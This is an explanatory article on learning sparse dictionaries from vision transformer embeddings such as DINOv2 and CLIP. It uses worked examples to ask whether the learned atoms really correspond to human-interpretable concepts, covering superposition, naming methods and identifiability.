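# Dictionary atoms learned from vision transformer embeddings as human-interpretable concepts

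## Image embeddings and how a dictionary is learned from them

A vision transformer is a neural network that turns an image into a set of vectors called embeddings. Other software then uses the embeddings instead of the pixels, for instance to classify the image or find similar ones. People cannot easily interpret these vectors, because each is a list of several hundred numbers and no single position reliably stands for a concept such as "runway" or "blue sky".

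Dictionary learning expresses each embedding as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. The set is called the dictionary, and each vector in it is an atom. An embedding's code is its list of weights, most of which are zero. Many researchers read each atom as one concept that a person would recognise. For example, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) decomposed the embeddings of an aircraft landing model to check whether its predictions rest on the geometry of the runway or on the haze and colouring of the picture.

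Calling an atom a concept can mean several things: that viewers agree on what the images that activate it have in common, that it corresponds to a concept someone labelled beforehand, that it reappears in a repeated training run, or that the model uses it, so that changing its weight changes the output. An atom can meet one of these standards without meeting the others, so each needs its own evidence. This evidence depends on what the embeddings contain and how an algorithm chose the atoms.

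### From pixels to embeddings

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, called tokens. To make this sequence, they cut the image into square patches, flattened each patch into a list of pixel values, and multiplied that list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches. They added a position embedding to each vector to mark where the patch sat in the image, and put one extra learned vector, the CLS (short for "classification") token, at the front of the sequence.

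DINOv2-S, a small model from Meta's DINOv2 family, divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It turns the 588 pixel values in each colour patch into a vector of 384 numbers. The CLS token brings the total to 257 tokens, and each stays a vector of length 384 through all the layers.

Each layer first runs self-attention, which mixes information between all the tokens, and then passes each token separately through a small network. Both steps add their results to the existing token instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the CLS token serves as a summary of the whole image. Each patch token still represents its own square of the grid but also contains information from the rest of the image. A dictionary learned from CLS tokens can therefore describe only whole images, while one learned from patch tokens can describe parts of an image, alone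 or in context.

In large models some patch tokens stop describing their patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that about 2% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model were vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest, mostly in plain background areas. A linear classifier could predict the position of an ordinary token 41.7% of the time, against 22.8% for the long ones. But on a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given one long token identified the type in 79.1% of images, against 17.1% when given one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they added a few learned tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and whose outputs are discarded, the long patch tokens disappeared. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*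 (2025) later showed how to add registers to a trained model without retraining it.

Dictionary learning minimizes squared error, so for the same relative error, a token ten times as long adds a hundred times as much to the total. A few long tokens can therefore pull atoms towards themselves. Of the DINOv2 sizes that Darcet and colleagues examined, only the three largest had these long tokens, and DINOv2-S was not one of the three.

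Research in this field often uses three families of models, DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a student network on 142 million unlabelled images to reproduce the outputs of a slowly changing teacher network, both for different crops of the same image and for patches hidden from the student. The smaller models then learned to imitate the largest. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to give matching pairs similar embeddings and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained SigLIP to decide separately, for every possible pairing of an image and a text, whether the two match. DINOv2 was trained without text, so captions cannot explain why one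 of its atoms corresponds to an English word.

### The dictionary learning problem

Take n embeddings of length d and write them as the columns of a matrix Y. Dictionary learning looks for a matrix D, whose m columns are the atoms, and a matrix X, whose n columns are the codes, such that DX comes close to Y. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, state it as

$$\min_{D,X}\ \|Y-DX\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d_j\|_2=1,\quad \|x_i\|_0\le k .$$

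The first expression is the squared error, summed over every number in every embedding. The condition on d_j gives each atom length one, because doubling an atom and halving its weights would otherwise leave the reconstruction unchanged. The condition on x_i allows each embedding at most k non-zero weights. Usually m is larger than d, so there are more atoms than dimensions. In the landing study d is 384, m is 512 and k is 8, so each patch embedding becomes a weighted sum of eight atoms, and the other 504 entries of its code are zero.

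Without the limit k, infinitely many pairs of D and X would fit the data equally well. The limit also encodes the assumption that an embedding is a sum of a few directions that each stand for a concept (the linear representation hypothesis). Dictionary learning minimizes reconstruction error under this limit and does not directly optimize for atoms that make sense to people.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and three older methods, k-means, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), as minimising the same error under different constraints. K-SVD, another older method, also fits this description.

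| Method | Constraint | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each code is a single 1 and otherwise zeros | The nearest atom stands in for the embedding |
| PCA | Atoms are perpendicular to one another | At most d atoms, and codes with few zeros |
| NMF | No negative numbers in atoms or codes | Parts can only add up, and the embeddings must be non-negative too |
| K-SVD | At most k non-zero weights, of either sign | An iterative search has to find each code |
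| SAE | Few non-zero weights, none negative, computed by a small network | Fast coding, but only codes that the network can compute |

Vision transformer embeddings contain negative values, so Fel and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with relaxed forms of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) that allow them. On four large vision models, the SAEs reconstructed the embeddings more accurately at the same sparsity.

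### Matching pursuit and K-SVD

Even with the dictionary fixed, finding the best code is hard. With 512 atoms there are about 10¹⁷ ways to choose eight of them, and the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case efficiently. Matching pursuit is a greedy shortcut. It begins with the embedding itself as the residual, r. It computes the inner product of r with every atom, picks the atom with the largest one, records that inner product as the weight, and subtracts the atom's share:

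$$r \leftarrow r-\langle r,d_j\rangle\, d_j .$$

Then it repeats the search on what remains, until it has used k atoms or nothing is left. (Many versions compare absolute values, so that an atom can also enter with a negative weight.)

A two-dimensional example shows how matching pursuit works. Let the atoms be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the embedding (1.2, 1.6). The embedding's inner products with the atoms are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Matching pursuit picks the third atom because its inner product is largest, gives it weight 2, and subtracts (1.2, 1.6), which leaves no residual. The first two atoms could also rebuild the embedding exactly, with weights 1.2 and 1.6, but the one-atom description is better because it is sparser.

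The greedy choice can also miss an exact code. For the embedding (1, 1), the inner products are 1, 1 and 1.4, so the method again starts with the third atom, leaving a residual of (0.16, −0.12). It then picks the first atom with weight 0.16, which leaves an error of 0.12. The first two atoms, each with weight 1, would have left no error. Orthogonal matching pursuit reduces this problem by refitting all the weights after every pick. Here it would reach zero error with the third and first atoms, at weights 1.25 and 0.25. Since the first two atoms also give an exact code, someone who reads the atoms as concepts would describe the embedding differently depending on which code the algorithm found.

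So far the dictionary was given. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, published an algorithm that learns it by alternating between codes and atoms:

1. Keep the dictionary fixed and find a code for every embedding with a pursuit method.
2. Take one atom, d_j, and collect the embeddings whose codes use it.
3. For those embeddings only, subtract the contributions of all the other atoms. Call the matrix of what is left E_j.
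4. Compute the singular value decomposition of E_j, which yields the single direction, with one weight per embedding, that comes closest to E_j. The first left singular vector becomes the new atom. The first right singular vector, times the largest singular value, becomes its new weights.
5. Go on to the next atom, using the updated values. After the last atom, return to step 1.

Suppose the current atom is (0, 1), and the embeddings (1.2, 1.6) and (0.6, 0.8) use only that atom. Both embeddings lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so one update changes the atom to (0.6, 0.8) and sets the weights to 2 and 1, which reduces the error to zero.

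The restriction in step 2 keeps the weights sparse. If the decomposition ran over all the embeddings, nearly all of them would receive some weight on the atom. Aharon and colleagues updated the atoms one after another because updating them all from the same old values gave worse results and typically needed more than four times as many iterations. If each embedding can use only one atom, with its weight fixed at 1, the new atom is the average of the embeddings that use it, and K-SVD becomes k-means.

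The algorithm only finds a local optimum, so the result depends on where it starts. Aharon and colleagues recommended replacing an atom during training if few examples used it or if it had become nearly identical to another atom. They replaced it with the example that the dictionary represented worst. These replacements reduce the error, but they also make the final list of atoms depend partly on thresholds that a person set.

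### Sparse autoencoders

K-SVD runs a search for every embedding. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one matrix multiplication. Its encoder computes the code x from the embedding y, and its decoder rebuilds the embedding:

$$x=\sigma\big(W_e(y-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat y = Dx+b_d .$$

Here W_e is a learned matrix with one row per atom, b_e and b_d are learned offsets, and the function σ sets most entries to zero. The columns of the decoder matrix D are the atoms. Gradient descent adjusts W_e, D, b_e and b_d together to reduce the squared error between y and ŷ.

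The variants differ mainly in σ, and the earlier example shows why that choice matters. A simplified encoder that uses the three atoms as its rows, with no offsets, computes 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 for the embedding (1.2, 1.6). The simplest σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It keeps all three values, so the decoder returns (2.4, 3.2), twice the original embedding. Matching pursuit avoids this double counting by subtracting the third atom's contribution before selecting another atom. A one-pass encoder has no such step, so training has to find rows and offsets that compensate.

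Early SAEs combined ReLU with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights. The penalty drives unneeded weights to zero but also reduces the needed ones, a problem that *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) and others call shrinkage. A negative offset has much the same effect. For example, an offset of −1.8 on each atom sets the first two atoms' weights to zero and reduces the third from 2.0 to 0.2.

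JumpReLU gives each atom a learned threshold. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so the threshold determines which atoms are used without changing their weights. In the example, a threshold of 1.8 gives exactly the right result, with the third atom at weight 2 and all others at zero. The number of active atoms varies between embeddings. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used a JumpReLU SAE with a target of 50 active atoms, and the actual count fluctuates around that target.

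TopK instead keeps the k largest values and needs no penalty. With k = 1 it also solves the example, but with k = 2 it adds the second atom at weight 1.6 and overshoots to (1.2, 3.2). A fixed k works poorly when images differ in complexity. BatchTopK keeps the kB largest values across a batch of B embeddings, so a plain patch of sky can use few atoms and a crowded patch many. After training, there may be no batch to pool, so a single fixed threshold estimated from the training statistics replaces this selection, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. Each embedding then uses k atoms only on average. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), which trained SAEs on the DINOv3-B vision transformer, BatchTopK with k = 32 used an average of 32.12 atoms per token.

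Matryoshka SAEs change the loss and can use any of these functions. They address feature splitting, in which one human concept spreads over several atoms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes how pressure for sparsity can break a general concept into narrower variants. A Matryoshka SAE orders its atoms and sums the error over nested groups, such as the first 500 and the first 1,000, each of which has to rebuild the embedding by itself. *VFUSE* (2026), which applied the method to a protein model, explains that this pushes the early atoms towards coarse, general features and leaves finer detail to the later ones. The designer imposes this ordering. It may match a hierarchy inside the model, but the loss would produce some ordering even if there were none.

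A dictionary learned by an SAE can be used with a different encoder. In tests on DINOv2, Valentin, Katz and colleagues applied matching pursuit to atoms learned by an SAE. Other methods change the atoms themselves. Archetypal SAEs, for example, require every atom to be an average of real embeddings.

Dead atoms and reconstruction error both limit what people can learn from an SAE. Dead atoms never become active, so trainers usually add an auxiliary loss that trains them to reconstruct the remaining error. Some error always remains. *CFM* (2026) trained a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 atoms on CLIP patch embeddings of length 512. Fewer than ten atoms stayed dead, but the reconstruction explained only about 73% of the variance. The atoms don't describe the other 27%, which is also part of what the model computes.

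Adding atoms to a dictionary does not always reduce its reconstruction error. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) trained several sparse autoencoder (SAE) variants on CLS tokens from CLIP and DINOv2-S. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, the reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs rose as the dictionary grew. Researchers choose the number of atoms, so it is not a count of the features in a model. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* relays a warning from the developers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for language models, that 30 million atoms would not establish 30 million features.

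### Search or single pass

An SAE gives up accuracy in coding for speed. A Stanford AI Lab post about DB-KSVD quotes two reasons for choosing SAEs over the older K-SVD, both from Bricken and colleagues, whose 2023 work at Anthropic made SAEs popular. The first is that SAEs scale easily to very large datasets. The second is a concern that iterative methods are "too strong", meaning that they might find features that are mathematically present in the embeddings but that the model cannot access because it does no iterative search.

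DB-KSVD largely removes the first reason. Valentin, Katz and colleagues precomputed the inner products that matching pursuit needs, updated different atoms in parallel across many processors, and processed the data in batches. For 2.6 million language-model embeddings, 4,096 atoms and k = 20, they report a running time of about 8 minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days or more for plain K-SVD. They also tested it on vision embeddings, using the CLS tokens of the roughly 1.3 million images in ImageNet. On DINOv2-B at k = 32, DB-KSVD explained 81.7% of the variance and the SAE explained 79.4%. The gap was wider on the smaller DINOv2-S.

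They suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the best score the problem allows. That is plausible for reconstruction, but we can conclude less about the atoms, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings equally well, just as (1.2, 1.6) has two exact descriptions in the example. Faster software can improve the search for what an embedding contains, but only experiments on the model can show what the model uses.

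### Where the methods came from

Sparse coding of images is older than these networks. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned dictionaries from small pieces of natural photographs, alternately updating the codes and atoms by gradient descent, and obtained atoms that looked like short edges at various positions and angles. Aharon and colleagues tested K-SVD on 11,000 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels from photographs of faces, and used the atoms to fill in missing pixels. The atoms in both studies were small pictures that anyone could look at, but an atom of DINOv2-S is a list of 384 numbers, so a person has to infer its meaning from the images that activate it.

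Researchers studying image classifiers applied the same mathematics to the networks' internal activations. Between 2019 and 2023 they published three methods for extracting concepts from these activations: ACE, which uses k-means; ICE, which Fel and colleagues class with PCA; and CRAFT, which uses NMF. In 2023 Fel and others showed that all three were forms of dictionary learning. In the same year two groups applied SAEs to language models, and the method spread quickly. In 2024 researchers working independently of one another trained the first SAEs on CLIP's vision transformer. One of these SAEs was trained using only the CLS token and ImageNet images, far less data than was usual for language models, but still learned atoms that responded to subjects as abstract as Italy or the First World War.

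## The argument that one atom stands for one concept

An SAE for CLIP can learn an atom that responds to Italy, but a few atoms with obvious meanings don't show that the rest have one too. The general claim rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they are the wrong unit to interpret.
2. The model stores each concept as a direction, and it stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap.
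3. Each embedding contains only a few of these concepts.
4. Dictionary learning finds the directions.
5. A person can recognise and name what each direction stands for.

If all five hold, every atom stands for one concept with a name. Only the last premise is about people.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

There is good evidence that neurons can be polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier older than vision transformers, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share a subtle property, the researchers looked at images optimised to activate the neuron. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing common to all three. Such neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with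 five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can do this. They generated lists of numbers, called each number a feature, and trained a network to compress each list x to h = Wx and then recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). When the network had two dimensions for five features, and most features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became active less often, it stored more of them by overlapping their directions. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

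A two-dimensional example shows why rarity matters. Suppose five concepts, dog, car, tree, snow and boat, have directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. An image with only a dog then gives an inner product of 1 with the dog direction, 0.31 with car and boat, and −0.81 with tree and snow. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU removes every false reading but also lowers the dog reading to 0.69. If an image has both a dog and a tree, however, their directions add up to 0.62 times the car direction, so its embedding is the same as that of an image with a faint car.

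Random directions overlap less in higher dimensions. In the 384 dimensions of DINOv2-S, the cosine between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.05. If eight concepts with random directions are each active at strength 1, the false reading for an absent concept is typically about 0.14. With a hundred active, it is about 0.5. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once, so the second premise depends on the third.

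Elhage and colleagues knew the right answer because they had made the features themselves, and they called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a real network uses superposition, because they have other possible causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three: perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons, features with a non-linear representation, and compositional representations that contain no separate features. As an example of the first, if one concept has direction (0.6, 0.8) and another (−0.8, 0.6), both neurons respond to both concepts. Since there are only two concepts in two dimensions, a rotation would separate them, and the dictionary would not need to be larger than the space.

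Elhage and colleagues point out that someone could rotate a set of word embeddings, undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and get a model that behaves identically but whose individual coordinates mean something else. Much the same applies to the tokens of a vision transformer, so we should expect individual coordinates of an embedding to mix concepts whether or not it holds more concepts than dimensions.

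### The linear representation hypothesis

The premises about directions and sparsity have a formal version. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of DINOv2, define the linear representation hypothesis for an embedding y of length d. It holds if there are a dictionary D of m atoms, each of length one, and a code x such that

$$y=Dx,\qquad m\gg d,\qquad \max_{i\neq j}|d_i^\top d_j|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \|x\|_0\le k\ll m .$$

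The equation for y comes with three conditions: there are many more atoms than dimensions, any two atoms are nearly perpendicular, and the code uses few atoms.

The strength of this claim depends on ε and k, which the definition leaves open. Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,000 atoms on embeddings of length 768. Any vector of that length can be rebuilt from 768 suitable atoms, which are only 2.4% of the dictionary, so the hypothesis is substantial only when k is far below d. Fel and colleagues set k to 8, a demanding value, and their reconstruction explained over 88% of the variance. Even in this favourable case, y = Dx is an approximation.

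None of the three conditions requires the directions to be interpretable by people. A computer could draw 4,096 random directions in 384 dimensions and build each artificial embedding from eight of them with random weights. The embeddings would satisfy the hypothesis, with ε at roughly 0.3, and a good algorithm might recover the directions, but no direction would stand for anything. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about SAEs. It adopts a verbal statement of the hypothesis that includes the phrase "aligned with human-interpretable concepts", but the mathematical conditions don't include this requirement. The paper calls the conditions "at most necessary but not sufficient", and notes that researchers who train SAEs commonly optimise for them and take human interpretability for granted.

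The theory of superposition doesn't imply that features are concepts humans can interpret. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and wrote with the one based on "neurons in sufficiently large models" in mind. Under that definition, a feature is roughly anything a large enough network would devote a neuron to, which could include something useful that no person has a word for or would notice.

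Linearity has some direct support in CLIP. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, placed two images in opposite corners of a blank one and approximated the composite's embedding as a weighted sum of the two images' separate embeddings. On ImageNet the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the sum had a cosine of 0.76 with the true embedding. For pairs of captions the cosine was 0.88. However, a cosine of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained. Some of the fit may also arise because CLIP's image embeddings all point in broadly similar directions, so even the embeddings of unrelated images would partly account for one another.

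Even if the model's directions exist, dictionary learning may not find them. That depends on whether the data determine the dictionary at all, a property called identifiability, and on whether each concept is a single direction. The interpretability company Goodfire found that SAEs split a concept that varies along a curved surface into many redundant atoms, and Fel and colleagues came to suspect that concepts in DINOv2 are regions. Either structure would undermine the idea of one atom per concept, even if every atom looked sensible.

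### The strong claim from Stanford

Valentin, Sindhwan and colleagues (2025) made the strong form of this argument in *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding*. They used a fast version of K-SVD to decompose CLIP embeddings of images from sbucaptions, a captioned dataset, and wrote that each vector in the resulting dictionary is "monosemantic" and has "a single, human-compatible conceptual description". Their method recovered about two thirds of the original signal, compared with one sixth for an SAE, and gave more diverse and more specific descriptions by their own new metrics. They concluded that they were the first to show empirically that the concepts in vision transformers can be disentangled.

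The reconstruction figures support only part of this. A third of the signal lies outside every description, and meaningless atoms could also reconstruct embeddings accurately, as the random directions above show. One sixth is an unusually low score for an SAE. When the same group later compared the methods on DINOv2, the two performed similarly, so the original gap may be partly due to a weak baseline or the particular data. The description metrics test the claim more directly, but a description can be specific and different from those of other atoms without covering everything that activates its atom.

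The later DB-KSVD paper is more careful and treats the strong claim as a starting assumption, which seems appropriate. Valentin and colleagues assume that a fixed, unknown dictionary of monosemantic features generated the embeddings, and write that finding it "possibly allows for interpreting" each one.

### How atoms get their names

The simplest way to name an atom is to run many images through the model, sort them by the atom's weight, and look at the top few. Chiaburu and colleagues kept the ten images with the highest weight averaged over all patches. Averaging favours concepts that fill the image over small objects. With 256 patches, an image with a weight of 10 on one patch and zero on the rest averages 0.04, so it would rank below an image with a weight of 0.1 on every patch.

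A larger problem is that the top images leave out most of the images that activate an atom. If an atom is active on 1% of a million images, the top ten are only a thousandth of those. They could all show cats while images that activate the atom less strongly include cars. Olah and colleagues had the same problem with neurons that seem to detect curves, and gathered seven kinds of evidence. Besides looking at top images, they rotated images, drew artificial curves, worked out the detection algorithm from the weights and rebuilt it by hand. They still could not rule out some other stimulus that activates the neurons rarely or weakly, and most atoms are tested far less thoroughly.

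What an atom appears to represent also depends on the choice of images. An atom for snow leopards will look like an atom for spotted cats if the dataset has no snow leopards. Partly for this reason, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) object to methods that rely on activations. In *From Weights to Concepts*, they analyse CLIP's weights instead, without any images.

For a dictionary learned from patch tokens, a heatmap can also show where in an image an atom is active. It colours each patch by the atom's weight there, so a viewer can see whether an atom with dogs in its top images is active on the dog, the lead or the grass. But patch tokens mix in information from elsewhere in the image, so a bright patch need not contain what the atom stands for. For example, Fel and colleagues found atoms in DINOv2 that are active everywhere except on a particular object. Someone who assumed that the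 bright patches contain the concept would name such an atom after the background, even though its activity there depends on the object being elsewhere in the image.

Inspecting thousands of atoms by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use models that handle both images and text. Valentin and colleagues showed the top images for each atom to GPT-4o-mini, which described what they had in common. Chiaburu and colleagues had a model caption every square in a grid over each image, then gave a language model the captions and the atom's weight at each square so that it could infer the concept. This ties the name to a place in the image, but the grid size strongly affects the result. For example, a square that cuts a bird in half may get a caption about feathers. Because the language model works from captions rather than images, it also cannot recover details the captions omit, such as blur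 or a faint texture. Researchers can score how well the resulting descriptions predict an atom's activity, but those scores need their own examination.

CLIP places texts and images in the same space, so atoms can be named without using images. Neuroexplicit's *Discover-then-name* (2026) first trains an SAE and then gives each atom the word whose CLIP embedding has the highest cosine similarity with it. This method always returns a word, however poor the match. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a vector for "a red apple". If the vocabulary contains only "apple" and "red", the nearest word captures only half of the meaning. They instead describe a vector as a sparse sum of several related words, which they find with a variant of matching pursuit.

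CLIP's image and text embeddings are also separated by a gap. According to the Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, most concepts that SAEs find in such models are active almost exclusively for images or for text. Many of these directions still carry meaning that links images and text, so the word nearest to an image atom can be informative, but the atom and the word are not the same direction. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so the method does not apply to it directly.

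Language may be too coarse to label some atoms accurately. *Case study interpreting manipulating and controlling CLIP* reports that many concepts from a CLIP SAE have an obvious visual meaning but are hard to label precisely. A person can recognise such a concept without being able to name it, so a bad label is weak evidence that an atom doesn't stand for one concept.

### Fixing the names first: SpLiCE

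SpLiCE avoids the naming problem by reversing the order. Bhalla and colleagues took words as the atoms, so each atom has a name before any image arrives. They collected the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a large public set of images and texts, after removing near-duplicates. CLIP's text encoder turned these into a fixed matrix C. For an image embedding z, SpLiCE then finds non-negative weights w by solving

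$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|Cw-z\|_2^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

The penalty λ typically leaves 5 to 20 words. To reduce the gap between image and text embeddings, Bhalla and colleagues first subtract the average image embedding from z and the average word embedding from each column of C, then rescale the results to length one.

The CLIP decomposition excludes negative weights because most concepts have no opposite. A negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning, and even antonyms such as "day" and "night" are not opposite directions in CLIP. Allowing negative weights improved reconstruction slightly, but the words matched human captions less well. This is a problem for K-SVD, whose codes can have either sign, because a name that suits an atom with a positive weight may have no sensible reading when the weight is negative.

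The decompositions can be informative. SpLiCE represented ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as a mix of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". It also linked monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers", and a manual check found purple flowers in nearly half of the monarch images in the validation set.

The embeddings that SpLiCE rebuilds from words were often no closer to the originals, by cosine similarity, than those rebuilt from a dictionary of random vectors. Yet they did almost as well as the originals at zero-shot classification, in which CLIP compares an image with a text such as "A photo of a dog" for every class and picks the nearest. Bhalla and colleagues infer that SpLiCE keeps the meaning and loses only non-semantic content, in which they include lighting and camera angle. But their own examples include images described as "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", which suggests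 that semantic and non-semantic content are not so clearly separated. The test itself could also explain the high accuracy, because it uses only an embedding's similarity to texts, and a dictionary of text embeddings is well suited to preserving that similarity, whatever else it loses.

A fixed vocabulary also cannot reveal a concept that nobody put in it. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words don't capture. Accuracy rose significantly once Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary. SpLiCE gives every atom a name, but CLIP may not organise images by those names.

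### Training the model to be sparse: Sparse CLIP

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) changed the CLIP model instead of decomposing its output. They trained it with a ReLU after the final layer, so that no output is negative, and with a much longer output vector. Their large model produces 55,296 numbers per image, 72 times the usual 768, and fewer than 1% of them are non-zero. This sparse vector is itself the embedding, and each position in it serves as an atom's weight, so there is no decoder and no reconstruction error.

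The sparser design lost little accuracy. It averaged 75.6% on six standard classification tests, against 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison, but it was worse at finding the right image for a caption (43.7% against 45.5%). Qin and colleagues could not tell whether the gains came from sparsity or from the extra parameters of the longer output.

Most positions respond to both images and text, so Qin and colleagues named them by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and choosing the words that activated each position most. For many positions, these words match the images that produce the highest activation. One position responds to British banknotes, buildings and food, and its top words are mostly names of cities. Another responds to both dog roses and rose hips, which a botanist might treat as one concept even though they might be separate classes in a computer vision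 dataset. Some positions changed meaning during training. One responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham.

Sparse CLIP avoids the concern that a separate algorithm has invented the atoms. Images can still be hard to describe, however, because an average image activates about 280 to 470 positions, depending on the model and the dataset. Bhalla and colleagues cite research in which people best understood explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that their findings from these models do not transfer directly to the ordinary CLIP models already in use.

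### Four senses of "corresponds to a concept"

Someone who calls an atom "the runway atom" may mean that it meets any of the four standards for a concept: people find it coherent, it matches a label, it is reproducible, or the model uses it.

The images that activate an atom have to be coherent at weak activations as well as strong ones, and viewers should also be able to predict which new images will activate it. This test requires no list of approved concepts, so the CLIP atoms that are easy to recognise but hard to label could pass.

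An atom can match a label without representing the labeled concept. In ImageNet, an atom for purple flowers would partly match the label "monarch butterfly", because some photos of monarchs include purple flowers. An atom can also represent a concept but match the labels poorly, if the model's categories are finer than the annotators'.

An atom that reappears when training starts from a different initialisation is not an accident of initialisation, but it could still be meaningless to people. For example, the tokens with very large norms in large DINOv2 models could produce such an atom in every run.

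Showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in SpLiCE codes of face photographs. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. This shows that a classifier that uses the rebuilt embedding depends on those words, but not that CLIP used anything like them to compute the embedding, because the weights were changed after the image encoder had finished. The distinction matters for the aircraft landing model, where an atom that every viewer recognises as haze is a safety concern only if changing it moves the predicted position of the runway.

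## Mathematical conditions for recovering the right atoms

The argument for reading atoms as concepts assumes that dictionary learning finds the directions the model itself uses. Even if a vision transformer builds each embedding from a few atoms of one fixed dictionary, an algorithm can recover that dictionary from the embeddings alone only if the dictionary is identifiable. This means that no other dictionary explains the embeddings equally well, apart from changes in the order and sign of the atoms.

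Without sparsity, no dictionary is identifiable. For any invertible m by m matrix A, replacing D with DA and X with A⁻¹X leaves the product DX unchanged, although each new atom is a mixture of the old ones. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for models in which any function, linear or not, turns hidden factors into data. Two or more independent factors with continuous distributions can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that each new factor depends on all the old ones, yet the new factors have the same distribution. For example, if a and b are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the same is true of (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The old and new factors can generate the same data, so the data alone cannot show which set is right.

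Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to identify good models without labels. They concluded that the task needs assumptions about both the method and the data, but did not claim that it is hopeless in practice.

Sparsity is one such assumption. Suppose a and b are usually zero and rarely active together. Most non-zero data points then lie on one of the two axes, so each needs only one non-zero weight. Describing the same points with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 takes two non-zero weights, so a search for the sparsest description picks out a and b. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a factor that is usually exactly zero doesn't have a continuous distribution.

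### When a sparse code is unique

The easier case is a known dictionary D, where only the codes must be recovered. If two different codes x and x′ with at most k non-zero weights each give the same embedding, then D(x − x′) = 0. The difference has at most 2k non-zero weights, so some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent. The smallest number of linearly dependent atoms is called the spark of the dictionary. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the resulting rule that codes with at most k non-zero weights are unique if the spark is greater than 2k. The three atoms used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), have a spark of 3, so the rule covers only k = 1. It does not cover the embedding (1, 1), which had two exact codes with two atoms each.

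Computing the spark of a large dictionary requires checking an enormous number of combinations of atoms. Coherence, written μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, and the linear representation hypothesis requires it to be small.

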